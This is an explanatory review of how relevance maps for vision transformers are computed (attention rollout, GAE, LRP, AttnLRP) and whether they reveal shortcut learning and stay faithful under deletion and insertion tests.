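# Do relevance maps of vision transformers reveal shortcuts, and does optimising them make models more robust?

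## What are shortcuts, vision transformers and relevance maps?

A relevance map is a picture that scores each region of an image for its part in a model's prediction. Image classifiers are models that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers use relevance maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that tends to appear beside it. Some also train a classifier until its maps highlight the object, hoping that it will then make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar images. Much of this work concerns vision transformers, a family of neural networks that a Google team introduced in 2020.

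In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) describe a typical failure, in which a vision transformer classified a picture of a lemon on grass as a golf ball. The relevance map for that answer highlighted the grass, and they concluded that the grass had caused the error. In a similar case, a tank under overhead cables was classified as a tram, and the paper's preprint adds a bagel among leaves that was classified as a horse chestnut.

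This natural explanation combines claims that need separate evidence. The map marks the grass, but that doesn't show that the model's answer depended on it. A lemon is roundish and pitted, so the model might also have mistaken a lemon on a tablecloth for a golf ball. Testing this would require changing the background and running the model again. Even if the answer did depend on the grass, that wouldn't show how often the model will make mistakes on new photographs.

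### Shortcuts and reliance

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. The standard example is using grass to recognise cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that do well on cows in pasture but fail on cows at the beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside a herd of grazing sheep. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

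In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when they moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by location. There was no way to tell from the training images which rule was intended, because at least three fitted equally well: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

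Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by how a rule performs on different sets of images. An overfitted rule works only on the training images. A shortcut also works on new images from the same source, but fails under a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between training and test images. The intended solution works in both cases. But Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition of shortcuts.

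A second vocabulary sorts features by their relation to the object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious (others say non-core) if it is likely to occur with the object without being part of it, like fingers for the class "band aid". The two vocabularies mostly agree, but a rule that uses a core feature can still be a shortcut. For example, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Skin is part of an elephant, so the feature is core, but a rule that relies on texture and ignores shape is a shortcut. Because the texture lies inside the animal's outline, a foreground mask (an outline that separates object from background) cannot single it out.

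Shortcuts are available in the data, but a given model may not use them. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when someone changes, removes or adds that feature. Singla and Feizi measured reliance by adding noise to marked regions and recording the drop in accuracy. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features reduced it by less than 5%.

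Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, isolate the features instead. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut in each dataset: a coloured square in the corner, a background that goes with the class, or a tint over the whole image. They then tested each model on images with only the object and on images with only the shortcut, and took the difference in accuracy,

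$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}},$$

so that a negative value means the shortcut alone serves the model better than the object alone.

Removing a feature and showing it alone can lead to different conclusions about whether a model relies on it. Suppose the ball and the grass are each enough to make a model answer "golf ball". Removing the grass doesn't change the answer, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on it, yet the model still answers "golf ball" when shown only the grass. A measurement of reliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which intervention produced it.

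### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, until then mainly a model for text, to pieces of an image instead of words. In the version most relevant here, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token to encode where the patch was in the image. It also puts one extra token at the front, the CLS token (for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image, so 197 tokens enter the first layer.

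The tokens then exchange information through attention. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares every query with every key and converts the results into weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $D_h$ is the length of each query and key, and the softmax makes the numbers in each row positive and scales them to sum to one. $A$ has 197 rows and 197 columns. Row $i$ gives the share that each token's value contributes to the update of token $i$. With only three patches, for example, the CLS row might be 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1. The CLS token would then receive 0.1 of its own value, 0.6 of the first patch's, 0.2 of the second's and 0.1 of the third's.

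Each layer does this several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values, and so its own table. A further matrix combines the heads' outputs. ViT-Base (ViT-B for short), the middle-sized model used in many of the experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A single image therefore produces 144 tables, with about 5.6 million attention weights in total, which a relevance map must reduce to 196 scores.

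Attention is only part of a layer. Writing $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the full computation is

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA is the multi-head attention just described, LN rescales each token, and MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. The terms after the plus signs are residual connections, which means the layer adds its result to its input instead of overwriting it. A token therefore carries its old content forward even if its weight in its own row of the attention table is near zero, and the table does not show this path.

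Attention also has no built-in preference for nearby squares. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. After a few layers, the token that began as a piece of lemon may therefore hold much information about the grass. It keeps its place in the grid, but its contents no longer belong to that square alone, which is a problem for any map that colours squares according to what happened to their tokens.

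After the last layer, the model uses only the CLS token to classify the image. A final linear layer turns that token's vector into one score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The patches can affect the prediction only through information passed from them to the CLS token, so many relevance maps start from the CLS row.

Vision transformers are also convenient to test because they accept sequences of any length. A researcher can delete a patch token outright, whereas a convolutional network would need grey or blurred filler in its place. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure a model's reliance on each patch separately. It defines the influence of token $k$ as $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$, the model's confidence in the correct class with all 196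 patch tokens minus its confidence without the $k$-th.

### What an attribution map claims

An attribution map scores the regions of an image by their part in a model's prediction. A relevance map is an attribution map that gets its scores by combining or propagating numbers through a transformer's layers. Each relevance map refers to one class, so the maps for "golf ball" and "lemon" can differ on the same image.

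Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a relevance map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. They note that this claim assumes the parts contribute independently of each other, an assumption they do not endorse. If the model responds to a lemon shape only when there is grass around it, no way of dividing credit between the shape and the grass describes how the model reached its decision.

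A map also shows only where a feature is. One of Singla and Feizi's heat maps covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it, and they could tell that the feature was the wires only after altering the image to strengthen that feature. A tint over the whole picture, like the one Dembinsky and colleagues planted, has no specific location for a map to mark.

The claim can be true or false, and it can look right or wrong to a person, and these are separate matters. Faithfulness is agreement between the map and what the model in fact uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, spells out a demanding version: the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is agreement between the map and what people think the model should use. Take a classifier that correctly labels a cow on grass:

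| | Map lies on the cow | Map lies on the grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the cow** | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible: a false alarm |
| **Model uses the grass** | Unfaithful but plausible: a hidden shortcut | Faithful but implausible: a shortcut found |

A person can tell the column by looking at the map, but not the row, which is what they want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also think it unproductive to ask for perfect faithfulness, which no map is likely to reach, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

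The case in the lower row occurs in practice. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained models with a penalty on the maps themselves, the maps changed much more than the models' behaviour. The share of attribution inside the object's outline rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on images with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. Conversely, some of the models trained without the penalty produced maps that marked the planted square. Those maps looked bad but were faithful, because the models were using the square.

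Context is often good evidence, so relevance on the background is not by itself an error. A small blurred shape on open water is more likely to be a boat than a car, and a classifier that ignored the water would lose useful information. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also respond faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though their performance drops much less than that of networks when the surroundings are missing. Chefer and colleagues, whose fine-tuning moves relevance off the background, found that the effects varied widely between classes and suggest that some classes need more context than others.

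A model's use of context is a problem if the link between context and label won't hold where people use the model, or if the model follows the context when the two conflict. For example, one of the vision transformers that Chefer and colleagues tested classified a school bus in the snow as a snowplow. Snow makes a snowplow more likely, but it should not outweigh a bus in plain view.

### The test sets

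Robustness here means accuracy under distribution shift, although the word often refers to resistance to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to fool the model. Most of the experiments start from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and measure robustness on test sets that differ from it. The last column of the table gives the percentage of images that the unmodified ViT-B classified correctly in the tests by Chefer and colleagues.

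| Test set | What it changes | ViT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Nothing: the standard test images | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that ImageNet models find hard | 16.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Other renderings of the objects, from cartoons to origami | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs | 35.4 |
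| ObjectNet | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, varied under control | 35.1 |
| SI-Score | Location, rotation or size of a pasted object | 33.3, 39.1 and 55.6 |

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists 50,000 images in the validation set, 10,000 in ImageNet-v2 and 7,500 in ImageNet-A, which covers only 200 of the classes. ImageNet-v2 is barely shifted from the original data, and Chefer and colleagues group the two together, but accuracy still drops on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-v2, attributed the drop to slightly harder images and found that the ranking of models hardly changed.

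The datasets differ in how much they involve backgrounds. Art and sketches often show an object on a plain background or none, which removes the cue for a model that relies on scenery but seldom gives it a misleading one. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify, whether or not the background is the reason.

The lemon comes from *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021), which pastes 614 objects from 62 classes, cut out of photographs, onto 867 uncluttered nature scenes to make 611,608 images. One part of the dataset moves the object across a grid of positions, another turns it in steps of 20 degrees, and a third scales it from 1% to 100% of the image area. It was not designed to study backgrounds, and it averages over more than a thousand pairings of object and background to keep the choice of scene from affecting the results. But every image puts an object in front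 of scenery it did not come with, so a model can fail on the lemon because of the grass or because the lemon is at an odd angle. ObjectNet has the same ambiguity, since it varies background, rotation and viewpoint together. Higher accuracy on either dataset may mean that a model relies less on the background, or only that it copes better with unusual poses.

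## How is a relevance map of a vision transformer computed?

The simplest way to turn the 144 attention tables of a ViT-B into one map is to keep only the 12 from the last layer, one per head, and average them. The patch weights in the CLS row of the averaged table form the map. More elaborate methods also use the earlier layers, then the class being explained, and finally the parts of the network outside attention.

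### Attention weights

Last-layer attention requires no computation beyond the forward pass that makes the prediction, but it leaves out most of the model. It ignores the value vectors that the weights multiply, so a patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector close to zero can add less than a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a long value vector. It also ignores the first eleven layers, so a high score on the lemon's square may reflect information about the grass that its token picked up in those layers.

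Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw the effect of this mixing in a six-layer text model, where the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. If one keeps only a layer's attention step and its residual connection, the new tokens are $z + Az = (I + A)z$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it represents each token keeping its own content. Rescaling the rows to sum to one and multiplying the layers together gives

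$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_h[A_\ell] + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads and $L$ the number of layers. The matrix product adds up every route by which a patch could have reached the CLS token, and each route counts for the product of the weights along it. The CLS row of $R$ is the map.

The derivation drops the value vectors, the normalisation and the MLP blocks. It also assumes that old and new content are equally large for every token in every layer, although nothing in the model fixes that ratio. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for what happens to the model's hidden states. In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the rank correlation between a word's score and the effect of blanking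 it out rose from 0.29 with last-layer attention to 0.71 with rollout. In a larger pretrained model, the rank correlation between the scores and input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

They also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities, so the narrowest pipe limits each route. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout. For 197 tokens, that is about 1.5 billion rather than 39,000, before counting layers. Later work has mostly used rollout.

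### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

A relevance map usually refers to one class, but maps from last-layer attention and rollout do not. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout estimates what reached the CLS token regardless of which logit is highest. It therefore gives the same map for "golf ball" and "lemon" on a given image.

Gradients can separate the classes. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when the pixel changes very slightly. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives the attribution known as input × gradient,

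$$S_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i},$$

with $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$ and $y_c$ the logit of class $c$. In a linear model without a constant term, these scores add up to the logit exactly. A deep transformer is far from linear, and its gradients can swing erratically between neighbouring inputs, which makes the maps speckled.

Two well-known methods are meant to smooth noisy gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) ran both with 20 images per map and judged that neither solves the noise problem in large transformers.

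If pixel values run from 0 to 1, multiplying by the pixel value also gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) avoids this by using each pixel's difference from the image's mean colour instead.

Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, it weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) tests a version for vision transformers that uses gradients to weight the heads of the last attention layer. This makes last-layer attention specific to a class, but it still ignores the first eleven layers.

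### GAE

The main proposal of the same paper, which later work calls Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), applies gradient weights in every layer and chains the layers much as rollout does. It first computes a layer map for each layer:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell\right)^{+}\right], \qquad \nabla A_\ell = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_\ell}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each attention weight is multiplied by its own gradient, the rate at which the logit would change if that weight changed. The plus sign means that negative products are set to zero before averaging over the heads. The result is again a 197 by 197 table, but its rows no longer sum to one.

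GAE then collects the layers in a matrix $R$, which starts as the identity because each token at first contains only itself. Going from the first layer to the last, it applies the update

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_\ell R.$$

At the end, the CLS row of $R$, without the CLS token's score for itself, is the relevance map.

A model with two layers and three tokens (CLS, object and grass) is enough to show the mechanism. In layer 1, the object token takes 0.5 from grass, meaning that the layer map has 0.5 in the object's row and the grass column. In layer 2, the CLS token takes 0.4 from the object token. All other entries of the layer maps are zero. After layer 1,

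$$R = I + \bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order CLS, object, grass. The second row records that the object token now also contains some grass. Layer 2 adds 0.4 times that row to the CLS row:

$$(1,\ 0,\ 0) + 0.4 \times (0,\ 1,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 0.4,\ 0.2).$$

Grass scores 0.2 although the CLS token never attended to it. A map of last-layer attention would score it zero, and a person reading that map would conclude that the model used only the object.

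GAE has no separate rule for value vectors or MLP blocks. They affect the map only through the gradients, which measure how the logit responds to very small changes in the attention weights. GAE also discards negative evidence by setting negative entries to zero before it averages over heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, with entries of 0.8 and −0.8 for the same pair of tokens. To a first approximation, their effects on the logit cancel, but GAE records an average of 0.4. A patch that only lowers the logit gets the same score as one that has no effect on it.

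The scores are also not shares of the logit, because each entry of a layer map already measures an effect on the final logit, and the update multiplies these entries together along a route. Doubling the weights of the final classification layer would double every logit without changing any image's predicted class. In the example, however, the two entries would become 1.0 and 0.8, and the CLS row would become (1, 0.8, 0.8), so grass would score as high as the object. Chefer, Gur and Wolf observe that gradient weighting typically makes the entries small. Multiplying small entries distorts the scores in the opposite direction, so that long routes count for very little.

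An earlier method by the same three researchers used LRP scores (explained below) in place of the raw attention weights. GAE drops these scores, which hardly changed the results on ViT-B and made the method much easier to apply. It needs one backward pass and a few hooks, small pieces of code that record the attention weights and their gradients. Another reason for choosing GAE, given in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, is that its formula is easy to differentiate and so can be part of a training loss.

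### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the logit and works backwards. Bach and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in 2015. It treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's portion again, until it reaches the pixels. Its central requirement is conservation, which means that the total stays the same at every layer:

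$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)} = y_c.$$

If conservation holds, the scores are in the same units as the logit, so a patch with a score of 2 accounts for a fifth of a logit of 10.

For a linear layer, the basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $W_{ji}$ its weight, $z_j$ the output and $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. Inputs can also receive negative relevance, so evidence against the class stays in the map.

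When large contributions nearly cancel, the relevance map becomes noisy. For example, inputs of 10 and −9 produce an output of 1, and a relevance of 1 then splits into scores of 10 and −9. Over many layers, this fills the map with noise. Achtibat and colleagues found that the noise is visible for vision transformers but not for language models. They reduce it with an existing variant, the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. With γ at 0.05, their setting for linear layers outside attention, the scores in this example shrink to 7 and −6, which still add up to 1. The best value of γ depends on the model, and finding it takes a grid search.

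The linear rule does not fit some operations in transformers, and early adaptations covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads but did not propagate relevance all the way to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), other early implementations left out the MLP blocks.

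*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies two places where input × gradient breaks conservation. One is LayerNorm, the step that rescales each token. Doubling every number in a token leaves LayerNorm's output practically unchanged, so almost no relevance passes back through it. The fraction that survives is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, where ε is a small constant inside LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and an ε of $10^{-6}$, that is about a millionth. The other place is attention, where the inputs determine both the content that moves between tokens and the weights that control it.

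Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as fixed numbers while computing the map. This makes those steps linear, so input × gradient conserves relevance through them. The method needs only a few stop-gradient calls in code and runs at least as fast as plain input × gradient.

The drawback is that CP-LRP credits the content that attention moves but ignores why attention moves it. Suppose grass changes the CLS token's query so that it attends to round objects. CP-LRP would credit a round object for the content it passed on, but would give the grass no credit for directing attention there. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, a newer method, holds the same quantities fixed.

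### AttnLRP

AttnLRP also propagates relevance to the attention weights. It adds a rule for matrix products and one for the softmax, and handles normalisation as CP-LRP does.

The output of attention is the product $O = AV$ of the attention weights and the values. Applying the linear rule to both factors counts everything twice. If a weight of 0.6 meets a value of 5, the contribution is 3, and the linear rule would credit 3 to the weight and another 3 to the value. AttnLRP gives each factor half:

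$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}),$$

and likewise for the values. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for sharing a joint payoff: if either factor were zero, the product would vanish, so both are equally necessary. But this is the kind of interaction that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, in which the parts do not contribute independently. Splitting the credit in half is a reasonable convention, and it does not describe how the model weighs the two.

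The softmax turns the query–key scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$. Its rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\left(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\right).$$

A score gains or loses relevance only if its weight received more or less than its proportional share of the relevance. For example, if two weights of 0.6 and 0.4 receive relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is 0.3 above its share and the second is 0.3 below. The two scores must differ by about 0.41 to produce those weights, so together they receive 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.12. The remaining 0.88 goes to a bias term and never reaches the image.

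Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that part of a softmax's output is not due to any input, since a softmax over $N$ zeros still returns $1/N$ for each. They also found that two earlier methods, which force all the relevance back onto the inputs, gave relevances of up to $10^{15}$ on the language model LLaMa 2, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

In normalisation, each input gets the same relevance as its corresponding output, $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$. The same rule applies to nonlinear functions that act on one number at a time, such as those in the MLP blocks.

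On an ordinary vision transformer, the rules for attention matter less than the choice of γ. In a faithfulness test on ViT-B, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax when speed matters. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* bypasses it on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, because doing so conserves relevance substantially better there.

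| Method | Depends on class | Value vectors and MLP blocks | Negative evidence | Work beyond the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | No | Left out | Left out | None |
| Attention rollout | No | Left out | Left out | One matrix product per layer |
| Input × gradient | Yes | Through the gradient | Kept | One backward pass |
| GAE | Yes | Through the gradient | Set to zero | One backward pass and one matrix product per layer |
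| CP-LRP | Yes | Own rules | Kept | One backward pass, and a search for γ |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Own rules | Kept | One backward pass, and a search for γ |

All of these methods take much less compute than direct interventions. Kang and colleagues, for example, delete the patch tokens one at a time, which takes 197 forward passes per image.

### What conservation guarantees

Conservation fixes the total relevance in a map, but whether the map is faithful depends on how the rules divide that total. A rule that assigned the whole logit to the top left patch of every image would conserve relevance and reveal nothing about the model. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) nevertheless gives conservation as one reason for using AttnLRP in its training method, claiming that it makes the map a faithful redistribution of the prediction. The formula the paper prints for AttnLRP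 also conserves the total, apart from a small stabilising term, but it divides relevance between tokens by attention weights alone, leaving out the value vectors and MLP blocks that AttnLRP was designed to include.

The total is less certain than the equation suggests. The constant terms in linear layers absorb relevance, as the softmax does. Achtibat and colleagues treat each constant as an extra neuron, so the relevance it absorbs still counts towards the total. Position vectors also receive relevance, which can be left out of the map because it does not belong to any pixel. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that ignoring this share violates conservation, and adds it to the map. This share could matter a good deal for shortcuts, because position vectors would carry much of the evidence in a model that classified images by location, like the small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained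 on stars and moons.

Even a perfectly conserved map explains only one logit, but the prediction depends on how the logits compare. For example, if roundness raised the logits for "lemon" and "golf ball" equally, it would score highly in the map for "golf ball" but have no effect on which of the two logits is higher.

### Other architectures

Many later models change the token grid between layers or limit which tokens can attend to each other. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) point out that rollout is undefined for windowed attention and that AttnLRP has no published rules for merging patches. Applying AttnLRP anyway means using ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing. On five such models, they found that the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew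 to several times the logit. The maps still looked reasonable and did well in tests of whether the brightest point lies on the object, because a map can have a clear maximum even if its scores add up to zero.

Their own method sorts the operations in these models into four types: linear maps, products of two inputs, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, so applying the method to a new model only requires labelling its operations by type. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims for similar generality by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already builds to compute gradients.

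### Filtering attention

Other recent methods return to attention weights and reweight or filter them. *GMAR* (2025) keeps rollout but uses gradients to weight each head. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) runs rollout separately for each head, which gives 12 tables for a ViT-B. In each table, it sets every entry of at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$ to one and all others to zero, where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the table's mean and standard deviation and $K$ is a number the researchers choose. The map is the sum of the filtered tables, each weighted by its largest entry before filtering. A second version first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, which makes the map depend on the class.

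Keeping the heads separate avoids averaging one sharp pattern with eleven flat ones, but it links the first head of one layer to the first head of the next, even though the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Reordering the heads within a layer, together with the matrix that combines them, would leave the model's output exactly the same but could change the map.

The filter also relies on Ayyar and colleagues' assumption that strong, rare values mark important regions and weaker ones are background noise. Achtibat and colleagues describe an earlier filter for rollout, by Gildenblat, that instead deletes the strongest values as outliers.

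Assuming that weak values are noise is risky when looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut such as grass may cover half the image and receive only a little attention on each patch. If the weight in every row of a head's table is spread evenly over the grass patches, with none elsewhere, the grass entries lie only about one standard deviation above the mean. Any $K$ clearly above 1 would then erase the grass from that head's table, even if the model relied on nothing else.

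## Do the maps describe what the transformer computes?

No rule for computing a relevance map guarantees that the map faithfully describes what the transformer computes, so researchers have to test it. Because nobody fully knows how a trained transformer arrives at a prediction, they test the map indirectly, by changing the image or the model's weights and checking whether the effect agrees with the map.

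### Deleting and inserting patches

The most common test removes image patches in order of their relevance scores, highest first, and records the model's confidence or accuracy after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence or accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion test adds the patches in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and confidence or accuracy should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

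Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives "lemon" a confidence of 0.9. Removing the patches in the order one map ranks them lowers the confidence to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.1. Using another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.4. The first map does better because it ranks the decisive patch first, while the other ranks it third.

A good result on a patch-removal test shows that the map's ranking of patches predicts how removing them changes the output. The test uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so squaring positive scores would not change the result. The effect of each removal also depends on the earlier ones, since the tenth patch is removed from an image already missing nine.

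Faithfulness correlation does use the size of the scores. It masks random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total score with the resulting drop in the output. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 13 attribution methods on eight image models. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference among the eleven methods that work on every model (p = 0.57). On ViT-B, attention rollout scored −0.023 and AttnLRP −0.009.

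In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlations to the models, whose predictions barely change when a region is masked. But the benchmark's set-up may explain much of the result. Each trial masked only 224 features, under half a percent of an image with 50,176 pixels. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map first, so a pixel that lowers the logit counted as if it raised it. The correlations are therefore weak evidence for or against any of the maps.

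### The missingness problem

Removing a patch from a photograph means putting something in its place, and a grey or black square is itself an unfamiliar input. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the lost content or the square. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of an image pushed a ResNet towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", which the black squares resemble.

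A vision transformer can drop the patch tokens instead. Jain and colleagues found that this largely avoids the bias, and that the transformer's predictions stayed closer to the original class as more of the image was removed. But the input is still partly unfamiliar, because a model that saw all 196 tokens of every training image has never had to classify an image from 60 of them with gaps in between.

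The problem is worst at the start of an insertion test, when the image is almost empty. Ayyar and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on photographs of Mexican buildings. AttnLRP came third of seven methods on deletion, ahead of rollout, but last on insertion, with 0.55 against 0.85 for rollout. Its insertion scores also varied about five times as much from image to image as those of the other methods. One possible reason is the checkerboard pattern that Ayyar and colleagues note in its maps, since the first patches to appear would be scattered squares. The low score would then reflect both how the model handles such images and how faithful the map is.

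### How rollout, GAE and AttnLRP compare

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) ran deletion tests with all three methods on a range of vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A higher score means that accuracy fell faster as the top-ranked patches were removed. The random column gives the score for removing patches in random order.

| Model | Random | Raw attention | Rollout | AttnLRP | GAE |
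|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 26.5 | 44.6 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 58.2 |
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| EVA2-S | 21.2 | 50.8 | 41.1 | 63.5 | 40.7 |
| BEiT2-L | 18.3 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| FlexiViT-L | 19.2 | 41.7 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIP-H | 28.0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 29.0 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 40.7 | 64.6 |

GAE beat AttnLRP on five of the seven models, but their relative performance varied widely between models. AttnLRP was hardly better than a random order on FlexiViT-L, yet it led GAE by 23 points on EVA2-S. A good score on one transformer is therefore weak evidence that the same method will score well on another.

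Benchmark results conflict even on ViT-B. Ayyar and colleagues ranked AttnLRP first on ImageNet, ahead of the LRP-based predecessor of GAE, which performs about as well as GAE on that model. Mehri and colleagues found GAE 20 points ahead of AttnLRP. The two teams scored their tests differently. They may also have set up AttnLRP differently, which could matter because the choice of γ alone more than doubled the score of the closely related CP-LRP in tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Each team was also promoting its own method, which finished at or near the top of that team's comparison.

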